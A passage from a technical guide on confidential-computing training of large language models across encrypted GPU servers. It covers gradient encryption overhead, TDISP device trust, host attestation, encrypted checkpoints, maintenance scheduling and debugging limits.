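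They did this with a method called ring all-reduce. Each of n GPUs divides its gradients into n chunks. In each round, every GPU passes a chunk to its neighbour. The GPUs need n − 1 rounds to add up the chunks and another n − 1 to distribute the totals:

messages sent by each GPU = 2(n − 1) for each group of gradients

The sender has to encrypt every message, and the receiver has to decrypt and check it. Training software also divides the gradients into many groups, so it can send the first groups while the GPU is still calculating the rest.

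GPT-2-XL has about 1.5 billion parameters and 6 GB of 32-bit gradients. When four GPUs train it, each GPU sends six messages per group of gradients. With groups of 25 MB, there are 240 groups, so each GPU sends 1,440 messages per step. With groups of 250 MB, it sends 144. The amount of data is the same, but each GPU incurs the fixed overhead of protecting a message a tenth as often.

On four GPUs, encryption made each training step take 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL. Sending gradients in larger groups reduced the GPT-2-XL figure to 3.03 times. The tenant can change the group size with one PyTorch setting, `bucket_cap_mb`. Very large groups delay sending, because the GPU can't send a group until it has calculated every gradient in it.

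NVLink encryption probably causes smaller slowdowns than these on current hardware. Blackwell has dedicated circuits that encrypt NVLink traffic at nearly full speed, according to a reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*. Consistent with this, Asad and Grunseid measured much smaller losses for inference on eight B200s, though training may slow down more because the GPUs exchange more data.

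The study by Lee and colleagues is more useful as a warning about traffic between servers, where software does the encryption and small messages carry high overhead. As of October 2026, no one appears to have published an account of a confidential training run across several servers. Companies may have done this privately, but without public results to plan from, a tenant who wants to try it should first test with two servers and a public model.

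### Trusted device connection

Intel's TDX Connect and AMD's SEV-TIO, which could remove the detour through the CPU, rely on TDISP, a standard that lets a VM admit a PCIe device it has checked. According to Gu and colleagues, the process works roughly like this:

1. The host starts a session with a security component inside the device, which presents its certificates and measurements.
2. A trusted component on the CPU side checks this evidence. On Intel servers, the TDX module has this role.
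3. The CPU and the device set up encryption for the PCIe link between them.
4. The VM receives the evidence and decides whether to accept the device.
5. If it does, the IOMMU lets the device read and write that VM's private memory. Intel's version marks each trusted PCIe message with an extra bit, so that the server can distinguish it from an ordinary one.

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that the CPU and the GPU must both support TDISP. Any PCIe switch between them must be able to pass the encrypted traffic through.

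For training, the network card matters as much as the GPU. If only the GPU supports TDISP, data for the other server has to leave through a shared buffer. If both support it, the card could read private memory, but the tenant would have to trust the card's firmware. TDISP protects only the connections inside a server, so the data still needs encryption on the network.

Software support was incomplete in 2026. The Linux kernel developers' summary for version 6.19 lists link encryption for AMD's SEV-TIO but only "skeleton support" for the TDISP operations that assign a device to a guest. In *PCI/TSM*, Kardashevskiy then proposed nine patches for AMD's next phase. One would stop Linux from forcing TDISP devices to use shared buffers.

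Intel's support was at an earlier stage. In May, *coco/tdx-host* (Gao, 2026) added a virtual device through which Linux can manage the TDX module, and Intel's later device support builds on this. Another set of patches covers only link encryption, which must work before a guest can admit a device. Intel last updated its TDX Connect architecture in June 2025, but in September 2026 it published a draft interface for a simplified version and warned that such drafts may change.

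NVIDIA's driver 590 didn't support direct access either, so a tenant planning a run for late 2026 should assume that trusted device connection is unavailable unless the operator can demonstrate it on the same model of server.

### Trusting every host

In the step described above, every server collects every layer, so one compromised host is enough to expose the whole model. Suppose each host has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a hidden interposer, independently of the others. For a job with 2,048 hosts, the chance that at least one has an interposer is:

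1 − 0.9999²⁰⁴⁸ ≈ 19%

The chances aren't independent, since one dishonest technician could alter many servers, but a large job gives an attacker more opportunities. Splitting the model by layers also helps, because each host holds only its own layers.

The servers also have to authenticate one another. Otherwise, the operator could add an ordinary VM to the job and wait for the other servers to send it weights. To prevent this, the key server can give each guest that passes attestation a short-lived certificate for that job, and the guests can refuse connections from any machine without one.

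When the whole job starts, the key server has to check 2,048 guests at once. If each check takes half a second and the server does them one at a time, the last guest waits 17 minutes. The tenant should test this in advance and run the checks in parallel.

### Encrypted checkpoints

An operator can't live-migrate a confidential VM with a GPU, and `cuda-checkpoint` has not worked in confidential mode. The training program therefore has to save its own state, which also lets the tenant control the encryption. Google Cloud recommends restarting from a checkpoint even for some machines without GPUs. It doesn't migrate its H4D machines, which use RDMA, because migration would severely slow their programs.

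A checkpoint of the 70-billion-parameter model needs 840 GB for the 32-bit weights and the optimizer's two averages. It can leave out the 16-bit weights because the program can recreate them from the 32-bit ones. In the two-server example, each GPU copies 52.5 GB to private memory, which takes about 5 seconds at 10 GB per second. The guest then encrypts the data and writes it to storage while training continues.

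The tenant can reuse the two-key design from inference, with a new key for each checkpoint. A master key in the key server encrypts each checkpoint key, and the guest stores the encrypted key with its checkpoint.

Giving each checkpoint its own key makes deletion easier. At one checkpoint every 10 minutes, the job writes about 121 TB a day, and the tenant can't confirm that the operator erases old files. If the tenant keeps both the master key and the encrypted checkpoint keys on its own server, it can delete a checkpoint's key and leave the operator with a file that nobody can decrypt. But losing the master key would make every saved copy of the run unreadable, so the tenant needs a backup of it at another site.

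The operator could also return an old checkpoint instead of the latest one, and the old checkpoint's authentication code would still be valid. The key server should record the step number and hash of the latest checkpoint, and the guest should compare them with the file before it loads any state.

Some training programs also copy each server's state to the host memory of a neighbouring server, because restoring from there is faster than reading storage. The sender should encrypt the copy before sending it, and the neighbour should keep it in the private memory of a confidential VM that has passed the same checks. If the neighbour is an ordinary VM, it should receive only the encrypted copy, not the key. The two servers shouldn't undergo maintenance at the same time, or the job loses both copies.

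Fast checkpointing software may need changes because NVIDIA's release notes rule out `cudaHostRegister`, which pins host memory a program has already allocated. Programs often use this function to speed up copies from the GPU, so the tenant should test saving and restoring checkpoints before the run begins.

### Singularity

Microsoft took the opposite approach with Singularity, a scheduler for AI jobs that Shukla and colleagues described in 2022. It lets the operator pause a training job, move it to other GPUs or change how many GPUs it uses, without changing the tenant's program.

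Singularity puts a layer of the operator's software between the training program and the GPU. This layer handles every call to the GPU, so it can track what is in GPU memory and copy it out. Before saving a job, it waits until all the workers reach a point where no exchange between GPUs is in progress. It then saves the GPU state and the program's own memory, and restores both elsewhere.

This design lets the operator use its GPUs more fully and saves the tenant from writing checkpoint code. But the operator must be able to read the model to provide the service, so a tenant who wants to keep weights from the operator can't use it. The tenant could run similar software inside its own confidential VMs if the GPU supported it, and decide when to save and where to send the data.

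### What maintenance costs

When one host stops, a training job normally has to stop on all the others, because every step needs results from every server. If H hosts each stop once every D days at separate times, and each stop costs m minutes:

hours lost per day = H × m / (60 × D)

With 2,048 hosts that each stop once in 30 days, the job stops about 68 times a day. If the job loses 10 minutes at each stop, it loses about 11 hours a day. With maintenance every two weeks, as on Google Cloud's GPU machines, it would stop 146 times a day. The stops would then take more than 24 hours a day, so the job would make no progress.

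Coordinated maintenance solves most of this. If the operator stops the hosts in four groups of 512, the job stops four times a month, for a total of four hours even if each stop takes an hour. With enough notice, the job can save a checkpoint just before each stop and lose no training work. A tenant should get the maintenance schedule in writing before renting the hosts.

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of a run on up to 16,384 H100s, enough to fill 2,048 eight-GPU servers. Of these, 47 were planned and 419 were unexpected, or about eight unexpected failures a day. Uncoordinated maintenance would therefore interrupt a job of this size almost nine times as often as failures did. Four planned stops a month would add little to the more than 200 failures in the same period.

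Meta still spent over 90% of the time on effective training. A confidential job would probably do somewhat worse, since a replacement host has to pass attestation and load its state over a slower path. If these steps add five minutes to each of eight failures a day, the job loses another 40 minutes, or 2.8% of the day. Such frequent restarts also make an offline key server impractical.

A long run can also outlast its encryption keys. The GPU combines its key with a 96-bit value that must never repeat. NVIDIA warns that in Protected PCIe mode a program crashes when these values run out, and the tenant must restart the VM to get new keys. No job could use up the values if all 96 bits counted messages, so the usable range must be much smaller, but NVIDIA doesn't give its size in the release notes. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe automatic key replacement, though according to the release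 notes from the same month, neither Protected PCIe nor Blackwell supports it. The tenant should ask for the current limit and renew the keys during planned maintenance.

### Debugging a run that fails

Training engineers often need to know why one GPU is slow, why the job has hung or why the model's error has suddenly risen. Confidential mode removes some of the tools they would use. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that it turns off the GPU's performance counters, because someone could use them to infer what the GPU is doing. According to NVIDIA's release notes, Protected PCIe doesn't support the Nsight profiler, and confidential mode blocks `cudaEventElapsedTime`, a common function for timing work on the GPU.

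GPUs in confidential mode also give the server's management controller only basic health data and disable JTAG, a hardware debugging connection. This protects the weights, but the operator may take longer to find a faulty GPU.

Devtools mode restores the performance counters and keeps the encrypted paths on, but it also sets the GPU to "ready" without waiting for attestation. A startup script that checks only whether the GPU is ready would let a training job run in this mode. NVIDIA says attestation fails for a GPU in devtools mode, so a key server that checks the GPU report will still not release the key.

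Engineers can do most of their profiling on a separate machine in devtools mode, using random weights and public data. A layer's speed depends mainly on its size, so the results should apply to the real model. During the real job, the program can record the time per step on the CPU's clock, the model's error, and the size of each layer's gradients. These numbers help engineers locate many faults and expose far less than a memory dump.

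Some faults appear only with the real weights or on thousands of GPUs. For these, engineers should first collect a stack trace from each program, which is often enough to explain a hang. If they need a memory dump, the guest should encrypt it before writing it to disk, with a key that only named staff can use. They should then examine it inside another confidential VM, since opening it on an ordinary workstation would put the weights in unprotected memory.
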